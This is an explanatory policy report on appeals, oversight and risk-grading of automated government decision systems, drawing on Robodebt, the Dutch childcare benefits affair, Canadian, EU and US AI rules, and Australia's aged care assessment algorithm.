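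The court sided with the tax office, so most of the pressure came from outside the courts. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the tax office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness, and he recommended compensation. He could criticise conduct that the courts were not stopping, but he could not order payment, and the tax office did not pay at the time. From 2018 journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents and showed that the problem went far beyond those families. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding information that the government was slow to provide. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month.

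In Australia, most of the tribunal's rulings went against the department, which could ignore them because they were private and did not bind it in other cases. In the Netherlands, the rulings were public and authoritative but supported a harsh interpretation of the law. Publishing rulings and making agencies follow them would have helped Australian claimants but done little for Dutch parents before October 2019, because the Dutch tax office was already following the court.

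A government therefore also needs people who can challenge a rule that the courts accept. The Dutch ombudsman could do this because he judged whether the tax office had behaved properly as well as whether it had obeyed the law. But he needed journalists and legislators to make the government respond.

### Making one ruling count for everyone

One remedy for the Australian problem is to require an agency that loses on a point affecting other people to either apply the ruling to them or appeal within a fixed time. It makes sense to allow appeals because one tribunal member can be wrong and members often disagree, but neither is a good reason to let the agency ignore the ruling.

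A fairer objection is that a government appeal puts someone who has just won through a second hearing. The department gave concern for claimants as a reason for not appealing, though the Commission was sceptical. The government could avoid most of this harm by paying the claimant's costs and promising to honour her win whatever the higher body decides.

Even then, someone has to notice that separate cases raise the same issue. The tribunal is well placed to do this because it hears from many claimants and has less reason than the agency to protect the scheme.

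The last step is re-deciding all affected cases, which the two countries did differently. Australia cancelled averaged debts as a group. Some people had probably been overpaid, so the state gave up some money it could have claimed. But recalculating hundreds of thousands of debts from old payslips would have taken years and put claimants through the same ordeal again. The Dutch government promised each affected parent €30,000 and then assessed larger losses individually, which left many families waiting for years. A flat payment or cancellation is a sensible first step when the agency's own conduct has made the true amounts hard to establish. It is less suitable where losses vary widely, as in the Netherlands, where some families lost homes or businesses.

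### Australia's new tribunal

Australia replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. Kyrou, who became the new tribunal's president, set out five changes he thought would prevent another Robodebt.

| What went wrong | What the new law provides |
|---|---|
| First-tier rulings stayed private | The tribunal must publish a decision if its president thinks it has significant legal or policy implications |
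| The department did not attend Carney's hearing | The tribunal can order an agency to take part |
| Nobody at the tribunal had to report the pattern | The president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic issues |
| Members reached contradictory results | A senior panel can issue guidance that other members must consider |
| A council that monitored administrative law had lost its funding in 2015 | The council returns, and can investigate systemic issues and report to parliament |

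The senior panel, called the Guidance and Appeals Panel, has two or three members, including the president or a deputy president. The president can send it a case the tribunal has not yet decided if the case raises "an issue of significance to administrative decision-making" and a referral is in the interests of justice. A party can also ask the president to refer a decision the tribunal has already made, because it raises such an issue or may contain a serious mistake. The panel then considers the whole case afresh, including any new evidence, and the agency must take part.

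When the panel decides a significant issue, its ruling normally becomes a "Tribunal guidance decision". Ordinary members must consider it in similar cases but, unlike a court's ruling, they don't have to follow it. Courts can settle a point more firmly. In 2025, for example, the Federal Court of Australia ruled, on an appeal from the old tribunal, that casual workers usually earn their income at the end of each hour, day or shift, depending on their contract.

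The power to refer undecided cases would have mattered most during Robodebt, because claimants who had won had no reason to ask for another hearing and the department did not want one. *The Administrative Review Tribunal*, a guide by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, lists contradictory results in similar cases among the issues that may justify a referral, so a split like 431 to 114 would probably have qualified. Kyrou believes the tribunal would have dealt with the scheme by March 2017.

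He may be too optimistic. He acknowledged that the department could have avoided a ruling by the panel, and its handling of Masterton's case suggests how. If an agency gives each claimant what she wants as soon as the president refers her case, the panel may have nothing left to decide. The president could refer another case or report the pattern to ministers, but during Robodebt the ministers were defending the scheme. None of the five changes requires an agency to re-decide the cases of people who never appealed.

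The tribunal is using its new powers. Its president issued his first notice of a systemic issue in December 2024, two months after the tribunal opened, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *News and updates*. Several of the panel's early guidance decisions concern what the national disability insurance scheme must pay for, while others involve different agencies. Australia's online safety regulator appealed against one of those others, published in February 2025, and lost in the Federal Court a year later, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The appeal meant a court heard the dispute in public, which Human Services had avoided.

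Early opinions of the panel are favourable. Lawyers Weekly's *Administrative Review Tribunal one year on* credits it with promoting consistency. In Legalwise Seminars' *Q&A with Robert Reitano*, Reitano approves of how sparingly the tribunal uses the panel but thinks the backlog of old cases is the most urgent problem. A better test of the panel would be how often agencies change their own rules after losing there.

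### Publishing the rules and the results

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also wanted to make faulty systems easier to spot before anyone appeals. Its *Report* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and plain explanations on departments' websites. Agencies would make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and a new or existing body would monitor and audit the systems for fairness, bias and ease of use.

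Letting experts examine the rules would have worked well for Robodebt, which used a written formula, but to check a machine-learning model they would also need test results. Reviewers' independence matters too, since the Ombudsman had looked at Robodebt's rules and still accepted the departments' view of the law. The Commission therefore recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the Ombudsman's office log its communications with the agency it is investigating.

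In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected a closing suggestion to end the special protection of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Progress on automated decisions has been slow. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, was still calling for a law to govern them in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*. The Ombudsman found the same year that the government had not met two of the recommendations in aged care.

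Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes another way to connect appeals with rules. Organisations that use AI for important decisions would keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. They would also periodically review recurring issues and explain publicly how appeals had changed their policies. Abiri's main concern is whether people accept an AI system's authority, and he warns that they will see an appeal process as a performance if nothing ever changes.

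A register of this kind would have exposed Robodebt's central failure without identifying any claimant. By the end of 2017, it would have shown that the government had lost a series of cases on the same legal objection and had not changed the rule. Journalists and lawyers could have asked why, and later claimants could have cited the earlier rulings.

The register would need to include cases that the agency settles or concedes before a hearing. Otherwise an agency could keep its mistakes off the register by conceding every case it seemed likely to lose. The register should also show how many people the same rule affects, because five lost appeals may look trivial to readers who don't know that the agency has applied the rule to hundreds of thousands of other people.

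## Who decides how high the stakes are?

Because an agency can lose case after case without changing its system, the safeguards in place when the system starts matter a lot. Almost everyone agrees that software that can stop a family's benefits needs more safeguards than software that sorts an office's email, but people disagree about how to measure the stakes and who should measure them.

### A disability case and its arithmetic

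The cost-benefit test that Citron expected to favour agencies comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits for about four years when officials decided, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. He argued that he, like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, should have had a hearing before his payments stopped.

The Supreme Court weighed three factors: Eldridge's interest in the benefit; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and the cost and trouble to the government. It ruled against him because disability benefits did not depend on being poor, officials could judge doctors' reports on paper, and hearings for everyone would be expensive. He could have a hearing after his benefits stopped, with back payments if he won.

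The result depends heavily on how a court measures each factor. The two sides in *Mathews* offered reversal rates from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those claimants appealed, and the Court relied on neither. It also considered the typical recipient rather than Eldridge himself. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home and his family was sleeping in one bed.

The test works least well when software repeats a small mistake. Suppose an agency suspends 100,000 benefits a year, 2,000 of them wrongly, and each wrong suspension costs the claimant $200. Holding a hearing before each suspension would cost $300 per case and catch half of the mistakes. Each hearing would prevent an expected loss of $2, so a judge would not require it. Adding up all the cases doesn't help the claimants, because the hearings would cost $30 million and prevent $200,000 of losses.

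But if 1,000 of the mistakes come from one fault in the software, a $50,000 test before launch could prevent the same losses. A judge deciding what one claimant is owed rarely has reason to order such a test, even though it is the only safeguard here worth its cost. The average also doesn't show who bears the losses. If the fault keeps affecting the same 250 people, each loses $800 a year.

Canada, the European Union and the US federal government have each tried to set an AI system's safeguards before launch by grading how high its stakes are. In all three schemes, the first person to grade the system usually works for the organisation that built it or wants to use it.

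### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires the senior official in charge of a programme to complete a questionnaire and publish the result before the system goes live. The questionnaire, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about the department's efforts to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV.

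The table shows the main differences between the levels as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set them out in 2023. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says amendments in June 2025 aimed to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, with published findings | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
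| Notice before the decision | None | Plain notice wherever people use the service | Notice, plus a public description of the system | As Level III |
| Who makes the final decision | Software may | Software may | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to launch | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

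Some duties apply at every level, such as testing for unintended bias and telling people how to challenge a decision. The directive does not create new appeals.

A single score can understate the stakes. Questions about the effects on people, including how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them, are worth at most 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system that scored the maximum for its effects and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31%, which puts it in Level II, where software can decide alone. Real systems will score points elsewhere too, but a grave decision made with simple software and tidy data may still get too low a grade.

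Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never asked what happens to people whose payments stop may therefore get a lower grade than one that has found out. A department may also be wrong about the answer, as HMRC was when it expected its travel match to cause eligible parents little trouble.

### The European Union's list

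The EU's AI Act uses a list instead of a score. Besides banning some practices outright, it classes certain uses as high-risk in eight areas, including policing, migration and essential services. The entry on public benefits covers AI that authorities use to assess eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

Under Article 6, a listed system is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed under its own name, judges whether the exemption applies and must document its reasoning. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from past decision patterns, or do preparatory work. It does not cover systems that profile people.

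Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Before using one, a public body must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who the system will affect, how it could harm them, and what the body will do if that happens, including how it will handle complaints. The body must send the results to a national regulator and tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them.

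Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the act can complain to the regulator under Article 85, but the regulator does not have to give the complainant a remedy. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a listed system can ask for an explanation, which must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She cannot use either article to get the decision changed. To do that, she needs a national appeal or, where it applies, Article 22 of the GDPR.

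Most of this is not yet in force. The EU postponed the duties for listed systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The articles on complaints and explanations have applied since August 2026. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying them, so claimants may not be able to use that right before the end of 2027. Public authorities may have even longer to bring many existing systems into line, because the act's 2024 text gave them until August 2030.

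### Washington's "principal basis"

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for US federal agencies. Russell Vought issued this memorandum, known as M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. Certain uses are presumed to be high-impact, such as deciding whether people remain eligible for benefits, detecting fraud and assessing the risk that suspects pose. An agency official can rebut this presumption by writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

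An agency with a high-impact system must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also accept public feedback where appropriate, and offer people a prompt human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system.

The memorandum replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in 2024 under President Biden, which had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that the new memorandum dropped the earlier version's notice and opt-out rules, so a claimant may be able to appeal but not know that AI contributed to the decision. She also can't enforce the memorandum, because it creates no rights for the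 public.

Two exceptions weaken it further. Pilots "of limited scale and duration" are exempt, though the memorandum sets no numerical limit on either. A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must base the waiver on a written assessment of the particular system, renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary.

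A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive in force since September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its AI rules, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers get no independent review and never expire. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions for waivers should still protect the practices M-25-21 requires, but they may not protect the department's own surveillance ban.

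States run many American benefit programmes, and the memorandum does not bind them. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal against an adverse decision by a high-risk system, with human review where technically feasible. That right never took effect, because the state replaced the act in May 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so someone who is refused a human review can't sue to get one.

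### One welfare model under three schemes

A machine-learning model might score everyone who receives a benefit and flag the riskiest claims. A caseworker would then look at each flagged claim and usually suspend payment until the claimant proves that she qualifies.

In Canada the model would come under the directive, which also covers systems that only support a decision. If it scored 95 of the 169 points, or 56%, it would be Level III, and a person would have to make the final decision. If the department also qualified for the 15% deduction, the score would fall to 48%, which is Level II, and the software could suspend payments on its own. The department would need many precautions in place to qualify, but these need not include having a person make the final decision.

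The EU would probably treat the model as high-risk, because its list of high-risk uses includes revoking benefits. Arguing that the model only prepares the caseworker's decision would not help the agency, because the model profiles people.

The same reply could succeed in the United States, where a federal agency could say that the caseworker's review, not the score, was the principal basis for each suspension. The table therefore shows the American rules twice.

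| Safeguard | Canada, Level III | EU, from December 2027 | US, high-impact | US, not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes, including for bias | Yes, by the provider | Yes | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Yes, and public | Yes, sent to the regulator | Yes, kept by the agency | Not required |
| Independent review | Outside expert, with published findings | Not normally | Someone in the agency who did not work on the system | Not required |
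| Notice that software takes part | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Explanation to the claimant | Yes, if she loses the benefit | Yes, if she asks | Not required | Not required |
| Human role | Makes the final decision | Trained staff oversee the system | "Suitable" oversight | Not required |
| Challenge | Agency tells her about existing appeals | Complaint to the regulator | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Only what other law provides |

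Canada would give her the most information. Of the three, only the American memorandum requires an appeal as a safeguard in itself, but the agency can avoid this by grading the model as lower-stakes. She would keep her other rights under all three, including the hearing that *Goldberg* guarantees to Americans on welfare.

Canada's directive would still apply if the agency replaced the model with a fixed formula. The American memorandum excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, and the EU act generally does too. Robodebt used a fixed formula, so neither the memorandum nor the act would have required anyone to assess it.

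### When agencies grade themselves

Letting an agency rate the stakes of its own AI systems makes some sense, although a low rating saves the agency work. The agency knows what its systems do, and a great many systems have to be sorted quickly. American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

About 12% of those uses were high-impact, down from about 16% in the Biden administration's equivalent categories the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The drop is weak evidence that agencies are rating the stakes too low, because it happened partly because NASA added some 400 entries, mostly for research. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been nearly 14%.

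The differences between departments are harder to explain. Veterans Affairs rated 59% of its AI uses as high-impact and Justice rated 36%, but FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rated only two of its nearly 450 uses that way. Neither was WISeR, although the memorandum presumes that AI used to allocate care under public insurance is high-impact. HHS could argue that clinicians make the decision, since they must review every WISeR refusal. It did not answer FedScoop's questions about its ratings.

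HHS also downgraded some systems. One office had reported a tool to prioritise a backlog of forms about the safety of children who had left its care, and had classed it as affecting safety. The next inventory listed a very similar tool that extracted information from the same forms, but the entry did not mention prioritising them, and HHS decided that the tool was not high-impact. If the tool had stopped ranking the forms, a lower grade might be fair, though failing to extract an important detail could still delay help for a child. HHS also planned a tool to make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays and did not even list it as presumed high-impact, though a student whose essay got a low first score could reasonably argue that it was.

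Agencies across the government reported 110 AI uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called that definition "extremely narrow". Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that DHS avoids the high-impact label by pointing to human review, and that this defence rests on a fallacy.

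Vought's memorandum supports both sides. It allows AI to be graded high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, and it recognises that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. But it accepts that AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. In August 2026 the government's personnel office, which thought agencies had been too cautious, used that distinction to advise that AI which helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic supplies the justification for the decision.

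That argument is sound if officials review the data independently, but the hiring and lending experiment in Italy and Germany gives reason to doubt that they do. An agency that relies on human review to lower a grade should have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

More grades changed around 3 April 2026, the deadline for agencies to add safeguards to high-impact systems or switch them off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy had reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which seems reasonable for office software. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to development or retired them, and reported on its safeguards for the other 90. Those four changes may show that the deadline worked, since a system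 nobody uses can't harm anyone.

A high-impact rating did not guarantee the safeguards either. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. DHS rated Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, as high-impact, but was among the departments that had published no update after the deadline. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS has not met even the administration's minimal standards. Formal waivers were rare, perhaps because agencies can avoid the requirements by lowering a system's rating instead.

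A low grade also makes a system harder to scrutinise. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report whether people can appeal, but only for high-impact systems that are fully in use.

### Letting outsiders challenge the grade

Canada already has outside experts check some grades. They review the completed questionnaire as well as the system, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025). But the directive requires this review only for systems graded Level II or higher, so the experts never see a system that a department has wrongly placed in Level I. Anyone can read the published questionnaire answers, but the directive provides no way to contest them.

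The EU act goes further. Under Article 80, a regulator with good reason to doubt a provider's claim to an exemption must evaluate the system, and can make the provider comply with the high-risk rules. A provider that misclassified the system to avoid those rules can be fined. An affected person or a campaign group could supply the reason for doubt through an Article 85 complaint, though neither could force the regulator to agree. This is the most promising of the three arrangements, but nobody will know how well it works until the high-risk rules apply.

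Outsiders also need to be able to check the grade. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is often hard to say whether AI was a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to say whether it was part of the process. *Contestability*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, comes close to using the easier test. It advises agencies to notify people when AI has "materially influenced" an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and it counts a recommendation to an official as material influence. The welfare model would clearly qualify. A broader definition also covers more systems that are harmless, but an agency could give those light safeguards.

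The memorandum also requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision to rebut the presumption, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that HHS's justifications were only two sentences long. A useful justification would state how often staff depart from the software's result and how the agency knows that they examine each case themselves.

A government could then let affected people, or groups acting for them, ask an auditor or ombudsman to change a grade. Critics of procedure would object that campaigners could use these requests to delay every new system. A short deadline and a review on paper would limit the delay. The reviewer could also start with the cases most likely to be wrong. American agencies excused 110 uses from the presumption, few enough for one office to read them all.

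## Several mechanisms at once: Australia's aged care algorithm, 2025 to 2026

Assessing a system before launch offers little protection if the agency later removes a safeguard. In 2025 Australia's health department told assessors they could no longer override the software that decides how much government-funded care older people get at home. Over the following year people asked for reviews, complained to the Ombudsman, obtained internal emails and persuaded the Senate to pass a bill. The case shows how these mechanisms affect each other.

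### How the tool decides

The software is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the department uses for the Support at Home programme. An assessor visits or telephones an older person, asks about her health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers. The assessor also uses whichever of 11 clinical tests seem relevant, such as those for memory or depression. One algorithm then sets the person's funding class and another sets her priority category (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*).

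The funding class depends on three layers of information, according to emails and talking points in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first is what the person can do for herself. The second is how well her needs are already being met. For example, two women may both need help to wash, but one has a daughter who comes every morning to help her. The third is "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of other people with similar needs.

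The Aged Care Rules, which set the legal criteria for each class, spell out only the first two layers. In October 2025 an official wrote in an email that the third layer consisted of regression equations, formulas that add up weighted factors, and that the Rules did not specify them. So a lawyer who knew all of a client's answers could not always have worked out the client's class from the Rules.

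According to HelloCare (2025), the department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence because it follows rules. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page about a possible future audit, also calls the algorithm rules-based. Outsiders could therefore check the algorithm directly if the department published all of it.

An official called an assessment delegate formally makes each decision. But the department reads the Rules as requiring the delegate to accept the algorithm's class for ongoing home care, which is the most important part of the decision. So if the algorithm puts someone in class 3, neither the assessor nor the delegate can move them to class 4. They can override the result only to recommend something else, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or a place in a residential home.

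### Why the department removed the override

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. HelloCare found that official guidance from May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the result, and the software had buttons for doing so. The department released the new manual on 31 October 2025, one day before the tool began deciding cases under a new Aged Care Act. In its talking points, the department presented the change as a clarification.

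The department argues that standard results are consistent and fair, because people with similar needs get similar funding. It also points out that the money is limited. These are serious reasons. American disability judges varied widely in how often they reversed the agency, and assessors might vary too. If the total budget is fixed, a generous assessor helps her own clients at the expense of people with stricter assessors.

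However, a formula can be consistently wrong about a particular group. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that the algorithm may award systematically less than experts would, and so could underestimate older people's cognitive and safety needs. The department could also have kept the override without giving up consistency. The software already prompted assessors for a reason when they used it, so the department could have compared their override rates and questioned those who stood out.

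If the override had been kept, each use would also have recorded a case in which a trained assessor thought the algorithm was wrong, and why. The department planned to monitor the algorithm's results, but these don't show which ones an assessor would have changed.

### Was the algorithm ever trialled?

In June 2026 senators questioned officials at an estimates hearing, where parliament examines government spending. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the hearing revealed nobody had trialled the algorithm before launch. But the department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The two accounts refer to different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

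The 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing wanted to develop a new classification system. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments over three months. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed the data, and its report is among the papers the department released. Taylor Fry did not examine the model, and it said its review could not show whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

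Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data could support a system that worked alongside human funding decisions, and thought such a system should run for a period without directly affecting funding. It understood that the department would test the system substantially before launch, and that the results would help determine how far a person kept the final say.

The trial also collected less data on some conditions than the total number of assessments suggests. Assessors used the depression and incontinence tests in fewer than 3% of assessments each, or with fewer than about 660 people per test. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not need them. Assessors also seldom used the tests of memory and thinking, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

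The 2024–25 assessments came closer to a trial of the algorithm, and the department says they led to changes in it. But the Ombudsman later found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. "Never trialled" is therefore too strong for the tool as a whole but fair for the final algorithm in its present role, because neither exercise tested that version while it set people's funding with nobody able to override it.

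Open Forum also argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. This is probably less serious than it sounds, since most people take only some of the tests and many small errors would not change their class. Its stronger criticism is that no studies show how well the results predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. The department could have gathered some evidence by asking assessors to choose a class before they saw the algorithm's, then having independent clinicians judge a sample of the disagreements.

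### Asking for a review

People can challenge their class by writing to the department within 28 days of receiving notice of the decision. Liao reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, which is about ten times as many per month. Publicity and confusion about a new system may explain some of the increase, so it does not mean that decisions became ten times worse.

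Even so, if assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate, assessors completed well over 100,000 in those seven months, and fewer than 1% led to a request.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 132 | 22% |
| Decision upheld | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
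| Not explained by the published figures | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 requests in which the department either changed or upheld the decision, it changed 59%. More people withdrew their requests than won. Some who withdrew may have got a new assessment, while others may have given up, become more ill or moved into residential care. The remaining 383 people were still waiting for an answer.

A reviewer seems to be bound by the same limits as an assessor. Even merits review can only produce a decision that the law permits, and the department says the Rules permit only the algorithm's class. A reviewer could correct a false answer or add a test that the assessor had left out, and the algorithm might then produce a different class. But if every answer was correct and the class still seemed too low, the reviewer apparently couldn't change it.

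This kind of review can correct an error in one person's form, but not an error in the formula, which was what most of the critics complained about.

### Assessors, campaigners and the released emails

Frontline workers criticised the tool in the press within four weeks of its launch. Assessors were well placed to notice a pattern because they saw many people's results and could compare each one with the person they were assessing. An older person knows only her own classification and may assume that everyone in her condition gets the same one.

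Politicians took up the complaints early in 2026. Egan (2026), *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that on 9 February Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care". In March an opposition senator, Paul Scarr, pointed out that the rule the department relied on did not mention overrides. Scarr sat on the committee that checks such rules, and he said the committee had seen no suggestion that guidelines would forbid overrides (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*).

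Scarr's complaint about scrutiny is reasonable, though a rule can remove officials' discretion without mentioning overrides. If a rule places everyone who meets certain criteria in class 3, an official who chooses class 4 is breaking it. The Ombudsman also concluded that current law gives assessors no power to replace the result, and so recommended changing the law.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, also said it had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, and people rarely report a classification that is too high, so the examples are good evidence that the tool makes mistakes but cannot show how often.

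Campaigners for people with motor neurone disease, which causes rapid and fatal loss of movement, won the first concession. The tool had repeatedly failed to recognise how urgently these people needed help. On 3 June 2026, seven months after the tool's launch, the government announced a priority pathway for them. A charity for one disease can see that the same mistake keeps happening to its members. People with rarer conditions, or with several common ones, may have nobody to do this for them, and the new pathway did not help them.

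A freedom of information request produced the emails and talking points, though officials withheld several pages as legal advice. The documents show when the department told assessors about the ban and how it justified the ban. They also show that, thirteen days before the launch, an official considered the Robodebt commission's recommendation that experts be able to examine government algorithms, and wrote that they could examine this one because it was "not a black box model". The department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026.

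### The Ombudsman's investigation

By April 2026 people had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was at first looking at the complaints, not the algorithm. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) asked the Ombudsman to examine the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review.

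The request mattered because handling each complaint separately would have had much the same limits as reviewing each decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Statement Managing Complaints* explains that the office can also investigate a whole programme on its own initiative.

The report came out on 26 October 2026, about six months after the investigation began and almost a year after the launch. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that its public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to comply with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them.

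According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman approved of the publication on 6 October but could not yet say whether independent specialists would be able to recalculate people's results from it. That is a sensible test of openness, because an expert who can enter someone's answers and get the same class can also change one answer at a time and see what difference it makes.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, or establish how often they were wrong. The report is therefore strong evidence that the department ran the system badly, but only indirect evidence that the algorithm underestimates people's needs. To test that directly, someone would have to reassess a random sample of people, including those who never complained.

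The main recommendation was a new law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed instead to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### The Senate's bill and the government's alternative

A Senate committee had begun an inquiry into Support at Home in November 2025, the month the tool went live. The terms of reference on the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program* page cover prices, financial hardship and the effect on hospitals, among other things, as well as the tool. The inquiry still gave critics a place to question officials in public. At one hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm.

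The inquiry also received evidence from inside government. In July 2026, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices among the causes of older people's faster decline and earlier moves into residential care. The submission therefore does not show how much harm the tool did by itself.

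In June the government was conducting a "rapid review" of how the tool set priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review would not consider human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, therefore introduced a bill to restore the override, which would let qualified assessors change results they judged wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool had been used, and would allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm had made a mistake.

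The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 with support from the Greens and Pocock (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The governing Labor party voted against it. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, had said in March that the tool was doing a good job. He now promised some form of human oversight, to be developed over the winter (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). His concession did not satisfy the critics (SBS News, *'Damning admission'*, 2026). The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and had not become law when the Ombudsman reported.

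The proposals for changing a result differ in important ways.

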